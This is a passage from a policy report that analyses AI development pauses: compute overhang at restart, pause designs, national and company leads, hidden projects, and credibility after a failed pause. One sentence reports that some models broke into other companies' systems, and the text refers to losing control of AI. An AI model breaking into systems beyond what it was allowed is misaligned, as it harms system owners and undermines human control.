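Barnett also argued that longer pauses store up more capability, which makes people more reluctant to end them. In the earlier example, if usable computing power doubles every year, it grows 8-fold in three years and about 1,000-fold in ten. A government facing a 1,000-fold increase might well extend the pause or lift it very slowly. But a long pause also gives chip makers time to cut production and researchers time to find other work. The worst pause may therefore last a few years and have a known end date, because that is long enough to store up a lot of computing power but too short for the industry to shrink.

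Development never resumes under an indefinite pause, so it does not count as a delay-only pause and poses no restart risk. Its drawbacks are the benefits of AI that people go without and the surveillance needed to maintain it, which require a separate assessment.

If temporary bans tend to persist, fewer pauses would end without an alignment solution, but those that did would be more dangerous. Governments would extend most of the pauses they still controlled, so the ones that ended this way would more often be those that somebody broke, in a crisis or out of fear of a rival. Heninger's argument therefore lowers the chance of a sudden restart after an average pause, but much less so after a pause that we already know has failed.

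### Designs for a slower restart

A government can plan to lift a pause gradually, but anyone who breaks the pause has no reason to follow that plan. An assessment of each pause design therefore has to cover both how it works in an orderly exit and what it leaves available to someone who breaks the pause.

The simplest design is a ceiling on training computation that rises in steps. Spreading the 125-fold increase over four half-yearly steps means raising the ceiling about 3.3-fold each time, because 3.3 multiplied by itself four times is roughly 125. But developers don't stand still in those two years. If usable computing power keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms return to improving threefold a year, the size of the steps makes a large difference:

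| Rise in the ceiling each half-year | Pace of progress compared with the old trend | Unused computing power after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2x | 1.0 | 125x |
| 3.3x | 1.3 | 25x |
| 7.5x | 1.9 | None |

Raising the ceiling in the smallest steps returns progress to its old pace and leaves the stored computing power unused, while the largest steps let developers use all of it but make progress run at nearly twice the old pace for two years. A government that controls the ceiling can in effect choose the recovered share, α. Careful developers might take a year to work through the extra chips anyway, so a two-year schedule would not be a much greater burden on them.

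A developer that abandons the schedule can still use all the remaining spare computing power. With 3.3-fold steps, a developer that broke away after a year could immediately increase its largest training run 56-fold. Slower schedules make the increases more gradual for developers that follow them, but they leave more computing power unused for longer. A stepped ceiling works well after a pause that ends by agreement, but it does very little in a war.

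Another design lowers the limit as algorithms improve. Otherwise, treaties that restrict training computation, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, would allow models to become steadily more capable. Suppose the limit starts at 10^26 operations, which about 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in a year. If methods improve 1.5-fold a year, inspectors have to reduce the limit to about 3 × 10^25 after three years to prevent progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, inspectors have to reduce it to 10^23 operations, which eight chips could perform in a year.

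Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggest that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. Nobody can reliably find as few as eight chips, for example. A limit on training runs that falls every year moves towards the breakdown point, and the pause may end there regardless of the treaty's terms.

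A falling limit also stores as much as a ban would, which raises the jump in the example from 125-fold to about 420-fold. Anyone who breaks the pause reaches the same level of effective compute under either kind of limit, but under a falling one nobody has had any experience with the models in between. A falling limit makes sense for holding capability still for a long time, but it needs a separate plan for the exit and makes an unplanned exit worse.

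Carlsmith's proposal, in which officials review each step before developers take it, deals with this better. If officials approve steps fairly often, the best legal models stay close to what developers could build, so developers have less to gain by cheating. When officials can't approve a step, unused capability builds up just as it would under a ban. After a pause that found no alignment solution, they might have to choose at every review between letting that capability build up and approving a step they aren't confident is safe.

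Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares it to a control rod in a reactor. The wait would slow development after each approval, and an agency could extend it. With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations of models could build on one another in a year, even if training took no time. That would usefully limit the pace of a restart in which AI systems do most of the research.

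Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator becomes a single point of failure because Amodei has no plan for holding its officials accountable. A new government could replace them or tell them to approve everything, so review slows a restart only while those in power want it to.

The ten-year "hardwired pause" proposed in October 2026 relies on hardware instead. Factories would switch from training-capable chips to inference-only ones, some of which might have a single approved model built into their circuits. Fithian and his co-authors Barry Eichengreen and Wesley Holliday write in Mint that governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived, so that nobody could use the old chips in a renewed race. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They would allow some training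 chips at internationally governed sites for declared, open research.

The article doesn't explain how training would restart. Progress would probably be slow at first, because developers would have better methods but hardly any chips to run them on. Factories take several months to make an advanced chip, and they would first need up-to-date designs. After that, a large industry that had been making inference-only chips could switch to training chips, and training might then grow quickly. Governments would still have gained perhaps a year to agree on a ceiling.

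Of these designs, only a hardwired pause would slow down somebody who ignored the exit plan, because a new president who repealed the law would still face a shortage of chips. But it would take time to put in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that suitable inference-only chips were one to four years away, and warned that people could probably convert some existing inference chips to training without much effort. If the pause collapsed in its third year, many of the old chips might still be in data centres, and the restart would look much like the end of an ordinary ban.

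The shortage also makes hidden chips more valuable. A country with 100,000 training chips would be one competitor among several today, but it could be far ahead if everyone else had scrapped theirs. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that the pause might not last without a thorough count of existing chips. Even if inspectors later found a secret stock, the countries that had kept their promise could not quickly train models in response, which, by the reasoning of *Agreements Have a Clock*, would give them less reason to cooperate in the first place. Keeping a reserve of training chips under international guard would help them respond, but someone could seize it.

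## Whether careful developers lose their lead

A developer with a lead can slow down at a dangerous stage without letting a rival go first. If it is seven months ahead, it can spend up to seven months testing a worrying model and fixing what it finds, and still reach the next stage first. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei applying this to countries. He thinks American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over China, and that if they slow down any more, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

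AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is worth most late in development, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are clever enough to help with alignment. An early pause that fails therefore seems to use up months of lead that would be more valuable later. But the group also points out that American companies can't yet stop a foreign state from stealing their models. A thief could have the newest model soon after its developers did, so the American lead is smaller than it appears. If companies used a pause to improve their security, they might have a larger real lead at the stages where they need it.

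The harm from losing a lead depends on how much worse the next developer is. Carlsmith gives an example with invented numbers, in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if the more careful of two countries builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and perhaps 10% if neither rushes. Staying ahead of the rival then lowers the risk by ten percentage points, and slowing down together lowers it by a further forty. However, a pause that ends without an alignment solution might achieve only a small part of the forty-point reduction, and a country that paused alone could still lose the ten-point reduction by falling behind.

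Some people also care about the lead for political reasons. Anthropic fears a world in which authoritarian governments set the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression. Carlsmith doesn't think advocates of a pause can dismiss this danger just because extinction would be worse.

### How the lead and the jump trade off

Suppose a developer seven months ahead of its only rival pauses alone for twelve months, and the rival carries on at its usual speed. The leader's position afterwards depends on the recovered share, α:

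lead afterwards = 7 − 12 + (α × 12)

| α | Jump after the pause | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5 months behind |
| 0.42 | 5 months | Level |
| 0.7 | 8.4 months | 3.4 months ahead |
| 1 | 12 months | 7 months ahead |

The developer can restart gently and fall behind, or stay ahead by passing quickly through the levels of capability it paused to avoid rushing.

Even a developer that recovers its lead is behind for a while. The rival overtakes it in the seventh month of the pause and is five months ahead when the pause ends. If α is 0.7 and the returning developer spreads its jump over a year, it progresses at 1.7 times the normal pace and retakes the lead after about seven months, by which time the rival has been in front for about a year. If the jump takes six months instead, the developer retakes the lead in under four months, but it has to progress at 2.4 times the normal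 pace. If a dangerous level of capability comes within reach while the rival is ahead, the less careful developer reaches it first.

The example assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader. But a rival that learns from the leader's models would slow down when the leader stopped, and a rival whose AI systems were taking over more of its research would speed up.

### When one company pauses

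If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month on it, according to Rodriguez. She expects a month's pause to set a company back further once AI can do all the work of AI research, because a rival could then run thousands of AI researchers around the clock and make several months' progress in one month. If the rival in the example worked at twice the old pace, a company that began seven months ahead would end its twelve-month pause 17 months behind.

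Few companies could pause for seven months without losing their lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November, which suggests that the gaps between them are much shorter than that. A company's American rivals would also hardly slow down if it paused, because they don't depend on it alone for ideas.

A short pause probably leaves α high for a single company, since it keeps its chips and staff. A longer pause gives rivals time to win over its customers, investors and best researchers, and the company can't get all of them back by training a larger model. A company that paused alone for years would therefore probably lose its lead for good, with only a small jump when it resumed.

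Two AI companies have made some of their safety commitments depend on their competitors' actions or progress. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to safety measures. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

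The new policy follows the logic of burning a lead, since the company will stop only when it has one. The policy is good evidence of how companies will behave but weaker evidence of how much a pause would harm everyone else, because a company that falls behind loses money whether or not the world becomes less safe. Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Zvi, who quotes him, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, which fits a willingness to give up part of a lead but not all of it.

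### When one country pauses

People who argue that the United States can't pause alone usually point to Chinese developers. In late 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, tried to work out what Chinese developers would do if American companies slowed down. It started from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average.

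Other recent figures are similar. Rodriguez, in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight. These estimates may share some of the same test results, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation. Epoch also dates models from their public release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

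The author then estimates how far behind China would be if it could not follow American work closely, and compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind. These companies train their models on the answers of American models, a form of distillation, and buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the original price. They also use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets.

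ChinaTalk took its estimate of the size of this benefit from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP started from the leading American companies' advantage in computing power, which is roughly 16-fold even when counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimated from past growth in capability with computation that this advantage should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated from published evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation shortens China's lag by about six and a half months.

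The 13 months are close to what this report's earlier example implies. Effective compute grew 15-fold a year in that example, so a 16-fold advantage is worth about a year. The estimate for distillation is much less certain because there is little evidence to base it on. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following closely is somewhat larger, since distillation is only one part of it.

AI Futures Project expects China to need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, even though it is now less than a year behind, because a follower can copy only what the leader has already done. A twelve-month American halt with no recovery afterwards might therefore end in a tie, whereas the simple example left the United States five months behind.

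A pause of several years could put the United States behind China. If China needed 13 months to catch up and then kept its usual pace, it would be almost two years ahead by the end of a three-year American pause. AI Futures Project would have the United States speed up again before China became dominant, so the length of the pause would depend on China's progress.

#### Compute limits and release delays

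ChinaTalk considers two policies milder than a complete halt. One limits what American companies may use to build new models, such as computing power or AI research assistants. The author expects this to erase a sizeable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability requires several times more computation than the last, so a company that gives up half its computing power doesn't lose half its lead.

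IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead American companies would lose. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, they lose a little over three months each time they halve the computation they put into new models. AI Futures Project proposes leaving only 5% of computing power for improving capabilities, which would be a tenfold cut for a company that had been using half. That company would lose almost eleven months, or most of the lead it would have over China if China couldn't follow closely. The estimate leaves out the damage to research from having less computation for experiments, so a long restriction would reduce the lead further.

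ChinaTalk's other policy lets companies keep building new models but makes them wait longer before releasing them. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months by following American ones closely, and American companies delay their releases by another six months. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer to learn from each new American model, so the gap between the two sides' released models might hardly change. The gap might even widen once unreleased models are counted, because American companies would keep improving theirs.

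A release delay protects the lead because development continues, unlike in a pause. But the more capable models still exist, and a foreign government could steal them or their developers could lose control of them. The delay gives testers more time with each model but gives developers no extra time before they build the next one.

Lighter rules would reduce careful developers' lead even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. That figure doesn't apply to a pause, which most advocates want China to join.

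#### A moving gap

American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. The defences work less well for programming, because customers can see which files the model edits and which tests it runs even when the company hides the model's reasoning. Programming is also where Chinese models seem to have gained most from American ones, and it is the skill most useful for automating AI research.

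Better defences against distillation increase the American lead, but they also mean that a pause slows China less. If the defences worked perfectly, the lead might grow to 13 months, and China would continue at its own pace while the United States stopped. A twelve-month pause would then leave the United States one month ahead. With no defences, China would start closer but slow down as it caught up, and the two countries would be roughly level after the same pause. Stopping distillation therefore adds more to the lead than to the length of pause the United States could take without falling behind.

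Chips may matter more. On 19 November 2026, a new American rule began to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it could use for frontier training. In its model, each tenth of the rented supply that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028, and stopping half would delay it by five or six months. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, since Chinese companies could still copy or steal American models.

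The effects may already be visible. The Chinese company Zhipu expected to release its next flagship model in November, but the new rule could delay it until 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with operations at Moonshot, another developer, said that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. However, the rule exempts computing power used only for recommendation systems, it does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and officials may not enforce it strictly.

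A larger lead might still not persuade American officials to pause. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks no lead will seem large enough, because people who fear losing find another Chinese advantage to worry about whenever the measured gap looks comfortable. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for missing chips. If Qian is right, each improvement in the American position will lead to calls for a bigger lead, and the United States may never use the months it has gained for safety.

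### Small projects with few chips

A government may worry less about an open rival than about a hidden project with a small fraction of the leader's chips. Carlsmith calculates how long such a project would take to catch up with a leader that had stopped, using an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. A project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half.

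A developer with 10% of the chips needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to reach parity. That takes about 3.3 halvings of the compute required, or 27 months at about eight months per halving. With 1% of the chips, the number of halvings doubles. Carlsmith's source gives a range of five to fourteen months per halving, so reaching parity with 10% of the chips could take about 17 to 46 months.

Some newer estimates of algorithmic progress are much faster:

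| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to parity with 10% of the compute | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x, if a pause slows research | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2.8x, Carlsmith's rate | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10x, Ho's best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16x, MIRI's median for catching up | 10 months | 20 months |

The faster rates fit this case better than they fit progress at the frontier, because a hidden project can copy existing models until it catches up. The first row allows for slower research during a pause, which Carlsmith expects if the pause reduces work on AI.

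Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing anyone from building potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years. That would be harder if the newer estimates of efficiency gains are right. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, inspectors who wanted to stop hidden projects from catching up with the leader for three years would have to keep each one below a thousandth of the leader's computing power. For a model trained on 100,000 chips, that limit is about 100 chips. At Carlsmith's rate of improvement, it would be about 4,500.

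The calculation also assumes that the hidden project never gets more chips. A country that openly refused to join a pause could keep buying or making them, and would catch up faster than the table suggests.

### When everyone pauses

If every developer stops completely and nobody cheats, the leader keeps its lead. Under a universal compute cap, however, the followers can catch up.

Suppose a careful developer is seven months ahead when governments cap AI at that developer's current level for three years. A follower that keeps its usual pace reaches the cap after seven months and is level with the leader for the remaining 29. When the cap ends, both can use the chips that have accumulated. In the earlier example, usable computing power grew fivefold, which meant a jump worth 1.8 years of progress. The careful developer therefore has no lead when progress speeds up.

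The leader might still own more chips. If American companies kept their 16-fold advantage in chips over Chinese ones, they could start much larger training runs as soon as the cap ended and soon be ahead again. If governments raised the cap slowly instead, the followers would stay level for longer, since neither side could train anything larger than the limit allowed. Among American companies, whose computing power is more evenly matched, the leader might not regain its place at all.

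Carlsmith notes that governments could try to preserve the current ranking of developers by freezing each one at its current level. Developers that are behind would have little reason to accept such an agreement, especially if it might last ten years. The lead would also shrink if rival countries had to share their methods before approving each other's next steps, even if nobody trained a new model.

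AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against a very fast restart if an international agreement collapsed. Carlsmith mentions a related idea, in which countries build approved data centres where their rivals could attack them if the agreement broke down. Destroying the chips would slow the restart, but it would also remove the advantage that a careful leader was counting on to regain its lead.

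### Who rebuilds the industry

A country that pauses alone could lose its AI industry as well as its lead. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that a pause by the United States alone would cause the industry to re-form elsewhere, outside the control of democracies. Leicht wrote the essay after Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres.

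He thinks AI has so far developed under unusually favourable conditions. Progress depends on enormous data centres, so governments can see who is capable of it, and there is little unused computing power that a breakthrough could exploit. Several private companies lead the field and compete for staff and customers, which he thinks provides some checks on each. Democracies also control most of the supply chain. If the United States stopped, he expects computing power, capital and talent to gather in another country. The people who rebuilt the industry would remember the pause and choose a place where voters could not impose another.

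According to Leicht, advocates of a pause accept that this could happen and answer that they want an international treaty. He doubts they would get one. The groups that might get a pause through Congress care about jobs, the environment and the power of large companies, and their politicians would want a victory before the next election, so they would probably pass a domestic ban first and leave the treaty for later. A single country that refused to join could then become the new centre of AI development.

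The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by restricting chip exports. Leicht objects that supply chains can move over time, and that other countries could pool the chips they already have. That seems right over ten years but less so over two, because making the most advanced AI chips depends on a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. A country that wanted to rebuild the American industry without their help would first have to replace their equipment, which is extremely hard.

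A government that controls the supply of chips can hold back an industry abroad for some time, as China's troubles in late 2026 show. Tencent's president told analysts that new American chip restrictions would slow the training of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot face a worse outlook because they aren't profitable and need new models to attract funding. The article also quotes a Shanghai investor who fears that talent will follow computing power out of China. Leicht expects the same movement out of the United States after a pause.

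Researchers have mostly stayed in America so far. Qian cites a study of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian says American companies attract researchers with computing power, frontier work and pay about eight times as high as at Chinese companies. A ban on frontier training would end the frontier work and limit what researchers could do with the computing power. High pay might keep many of them for a year or two, particularly if they expected the ban to end, but probably not for ten years.

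Leicht's argument also depends on the design of the pause. A moratorium on building data centres encourages companies to put their next ones abroad, where another government could later allow training. A ban on training that left companies free to serve customers would keep the chips in use in the United States and the engineers who run them employed there. When that pause ended, the industry would be much more likely to restart in the United States, and it would restart faster because the chips would already be in place.

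## Whether later warnings are believed less

Leicht expects the people who rebuild the AI industry after a pause to remember it. Voters and politicians would remember it too. Suppose a three-year ban on frontier training ends with neither a catastrophe nor an alignment solution, and two years later many of the same researchers say that a new generation of models is too dangerous to build. Governments might ignore them even if they are right.

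The worry that later warnings will be believed less usually combines three claims: that audiences stop believing people who raise an alarm when no disaster follows, that a pause costs so much that it creates lasting opposition, and that a pause without results shows that waiting can't solve the problem. Any of these could be true without the others.

### How much trust a careful observer should lose

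Imagine an observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the advocates of a pause are reliable judges of AI. The advocates say that three years would give researchers a fair chance of solving alignment. The observer thinks the pause will end without a solution with probability 0.6 if the advocates are reliable and 0.9 if they aren't. When it does end that way, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the observer's new level of trust:

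(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

Trust falls from 50% to 40%. A second failure of the same kind would reduce it to about 31%.

If the advocates had promised only time, in which governments could pass laws and researchers could study existing models, the observer would have no reason to think a solution more likely if they were reliable. Failure would then be equally probable either way, and trust would stay at 50%. The loss depends on what the advocates promised:

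| Promise | Chance of no solution if advocates are reliable | If they are unreliable | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solution, almost certainly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| A fair chance of a solution | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Only time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

Advocates can gain trust from a pause even if it leaves alignment unsolved. Suppose they promise that the pause will produce better tests for deceptive models, and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the advocates are reliable. The observer puts the chance of the tests arriving at 80% if the advocates are reliable and 40% if they aren't. If the tests arrive, that result alone raises the observer's trust in the advocates from 50% to 67%.

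A government deciding whether to pause should also weigh the possible loss of trust against the possible gain. In the middle row of the table, the observer gives the pause a 25% chance of success, and success would raise trust to 80%. Trust would fall if the pause failed, but the average over both outcomes stays at 50%.

A pause that promises only time has disadvantages too. It is harder to sell to voters than one that might solve the problem, so advocates will be tempted to promise more. Knowing when to end it is also harder. Carlsmith suggests that people who gain time for general preparation, instead of technical research, may find it harder to say when they are ready enough.

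The lack of a disaster during the pause shouldn't change the observer's trust in the advocates. Nobody will have built the more capable models, so the three years will pass without disaster from them whether they would have been deadly or harmless. The observer gets useful evidence only after development resumes. If developers then pass the level that advocates called dangerous and nothing terrible happens, the observer should trust the advocates somewhat less. But if the advocates had put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and unreliable advocates are those who warn when there is no danger, an observer who was 50% confident that the advocates were reliable should still be 44% confident.

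Katja Grace, who helped found AI Impacts, makes a similar point on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to an alarm, it is worth accepting up to ninety-nine false alarms to prevent one wolf attack. So most good warnings about unlikely disasters will not be followed by a disaster. Grace doesn't want to excuse every alarmist this way, so she proposes collecting people's predictions and scoring them over time. That would work for many small forecasts about AI, but pauses are rare, and the result of one pause gives very little to score.

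### How people react to false alarms

Real audiences don't apply Bayes' rule. At a *New York Times* round table in late 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" and that people were starting to discount their predictions. Grace says that several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about an earlier GPT model. She doesn't know of anyone who did, but she thinks that rushing to deny the charge wrongly implies that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful.

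The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather forecasting, and it is mixed. Around three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies by place, so researchers can compare how people respond. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

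*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found a plausible causal chain: where false alarms were more common, people thought the warnings less accurate, so they trusted the National Weather Service less and were less willing to act on hypothetical warnings. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre, similarly reports that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with many false alarms, but adds that openness from the agencies can reduce the scepticism.

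Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached a different conclusion from a survey in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false-alarm rate in people's counties nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took shelter. People didn't know the local rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. The paper suggests that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown".

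The evidence from tornado warnings offers pause advocates only limited reassurance. People in Alabama may not notice how many tornado warnings are false alarms, but everyone would know that governments had stopped AI for three years and started again without a solution. Obeying a tornado warning also takes a family perhaps half an hour in the basement, a much smaller sacrifice than another AI pause. However, a pause would be harder to dismiss as a false alarm, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Both sides could therefore keep their existing beliefs, and trust in later warnings might become more polarized rather than much lower overall.

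A loss of trust can do harm later, when people respond too little to an accurate warning. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) modelled a society that prepares less for floods after its warning system raises false alarms. In the model, several false alarms in a row lowered trust so much that a later severe flood did more damage than it would have otherwise, even though forecasters had predicted it correctly. The model assumes that false alarms reduce trust, so it is not evidence that they do.

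Fear of losing trust can also keep experts quiet. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but enormous risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus and could recommend a $10 billion vaccine programme. Their likelihood of speaking up, on a seven-point scale, averaged 4.56 among those who would have to give their names and 5.25 among those who could stay anonymous. In another study, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely AI catastrophe than for warning of a smaller but likely harm.

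People who fear being blamed for a false alarm are partly right. Study participants thought a decision to warn was less justifiable when the danger hadn't materialised, even though the person warning could not have known how things would turn out. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake. After a failed pause, some researchers might say nothing about a dangerous model because they remember what happened to those who spoke up before. These studies mostly asked people to imagine a situation, so they don't show how many would stay silent in practice.

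When someone had warned that a risk was unlikely but still worth preparing for, and it didn't occur, people blamed them less and trusted them more than when the warning gave no probability. Advocates of a pause could also state beforehand how likely they think it is to end without an alignment solution.

Research from the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that telling people beforehand that expert advice may change can prevent a loss of trust when it does. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) gave 300 people in Canada and the United States short passages about official advice on masks, distancing and similar matters. Some passages stressed that the advice had changed, others that it had stayed the same. People who read about the changes thought less of scientists and health officials, and the Canadians among them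 were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app. In a second study, of 1,399 people, these negative effects disappeared among those who first read an explanation that scientific knowledge evolves and advice changes with it.

Reading a few paragraphs in an experiment is a much weaker test than living through years of argument over a policy that cost billions. People may also have forgotten the caveats by the time a pause ends, especially if politicians who wanted it passed left them out.

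### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no company stopped. Larger models came out within a couple of years, and so far none has caused the loss of human control the letter warned about. Someone who counts every unfulfilled warning as a false alarm would expect the next such appeal to have attracted less support.

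The calls for restraint in 2026 came from people closer to the technology than those behind earlier calls. Employees of the leading AI companies signed the July letter, and Amodei runs one of them. Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Polls in 2023 already showed that most Americans favored slowing down, so the biggest change seems to have been inside the industry.

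The letter's failure evidently didn't permanently discredit later warnings. But the letter's demand was ignored, which is different from a pause being tried and failing. Nobody lost money because of the letter, and its supporters could say that nobody had tried their proposal. Models also became much more capable in those three years, and some broke into other companies' systems. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, so his change of position had more to do with the new models than with the letter.

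While developers keep building more capable systems, people who warned early about AI can point to each new one as a sign of where things are heading. During a pause, they would have no new systems to point to. After three years of familiar models, the public might relax about AI and trust the warnings less, even if nobody could show that they had been wrong. A jump in capability after development resumed would quickly bring the alarm back, but governments might already have dismantled the means to respond.

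The 2023 letter is also a good example of a large promise. It called on developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that would make their systems safe beyond reasonable doubt. Even if companies had agreed, it seems very likely that they would have produced no such rules by September 2023. The letter's signatories would then have been much closer to the first row of the table than to the last. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk commits him to less, because no single result would refute it.

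### Opposition that outlasts the pause

The burden of a pause might turn even people who believed the warnings into opponents. The usual comparison is with repeated lockdowns. As the pandemic went on, people in many countries kept less distance from one another, while mask-wearing, which is much less burdensome, held up better. Opponents of the restrictions also had time to organise, so a government that tried a lockdown today would probably meet more resistance than in early 2020.

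Most people would hardly notice an AI pause in daily life, since they would miss only improvements they had never seen. AI companies, their investors and suppliers, and towns that had expected a new data centre would lose the most. A small group with large losses often lobbies more effectively than a public with a mild preference. After a failed pause, AI companies could tell every legislator what it had cost them and ask what it had achieved. Heninger argues that a long ban would leave the industry with less money and influence, which would weaken its lobbying, though less so if companies keep earning tens of billions of dollars from existing models.

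An early pause could also lose supporters if it were badly timed. If current models were not very dangerous and only one country stopped, critics could truthfully say that the pause had reduced the risk very little and let rivals catch up. Carlsmith worries about cases like this, where a poorly calibrated or badly executed effort produces backlash or polarisation without a corresponding gain in safety. He proposes building the ability to slow down and using it as evidence of danger grows, so that each use is easier to justify.

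Leicht thinks American politics makes a bad version of a pause more likely than a good one. He expects the idea to attract the populist left and right. Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez's bill to stop data centre construction fits this pattern, as Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, soon expressed sympathy with their concerns. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Leicht notes that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, made almost no progress.

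The two flanks have already cooperated successfully in opposing attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Leicht thinks that was easier because they only had to block something. To pass a pause, they would have to agree on its details, and people mainly worried about catastrophe would be the weakest group in the negotiations. That group might get a ban on data centres but lose the export controls, or get limits on releasing models but none on developing them inside companies.

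A badly drafted pause is likely to fail whether or not its advocates are reliable, so a careful observer would learn little from its failure about whether their warnings were right. But many voters would probably remember only that the country had tried a pause and it hadn't worked, and they would hold that against much better proposals.

Leicht also thinks a pause proposal can do harm without passing. Activists often defend extreme demands by saying that they make moderate ones look reasonable. He argues that this works only if there are moderates who share the same goal, and he found none. Senators Warner and Fetterman, both moderate Democrats, attacked the data centre bill within hours, and critics called it "idiocy" and "China First". A politician who wants to support some AI regulation can easily avoid seeming hostile to technology by condemning the pause. Leicht expects moderates who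 do borrow from the movement to take its popular arguments about jobs and leave out the catastrophic risks.

Later events only partly support Leicht. When Amodei called for slower development, he also rejected a full stop, which is the kind of distancing Leicht predicted. But Amodei's proposals are a milder form of restraint, and his main reason for them is the danger of losing control of AI. He looks much like the moderate ally Leicht thought was missing, although nobody can show that campaigners for a pause made his position easier to take. Sanders has also gone beyond data centres, and his bill with Representative Casar to outlaw superintelligent AI is much closer to what safety advocates want.

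None of this is direct evidence about the politics after a failed pause, because the United States hasn't had one. Leicht's argument suggests that the damage would vary a lot with who passed the pause and why. If it began as an attack on technology companies, their allies could easily reverse it and then mock it. A pause that followed a serious accident and had support from the companies' own researchers might leave much less resentment, even if it solved nothing.

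### Whether waiting looks useless

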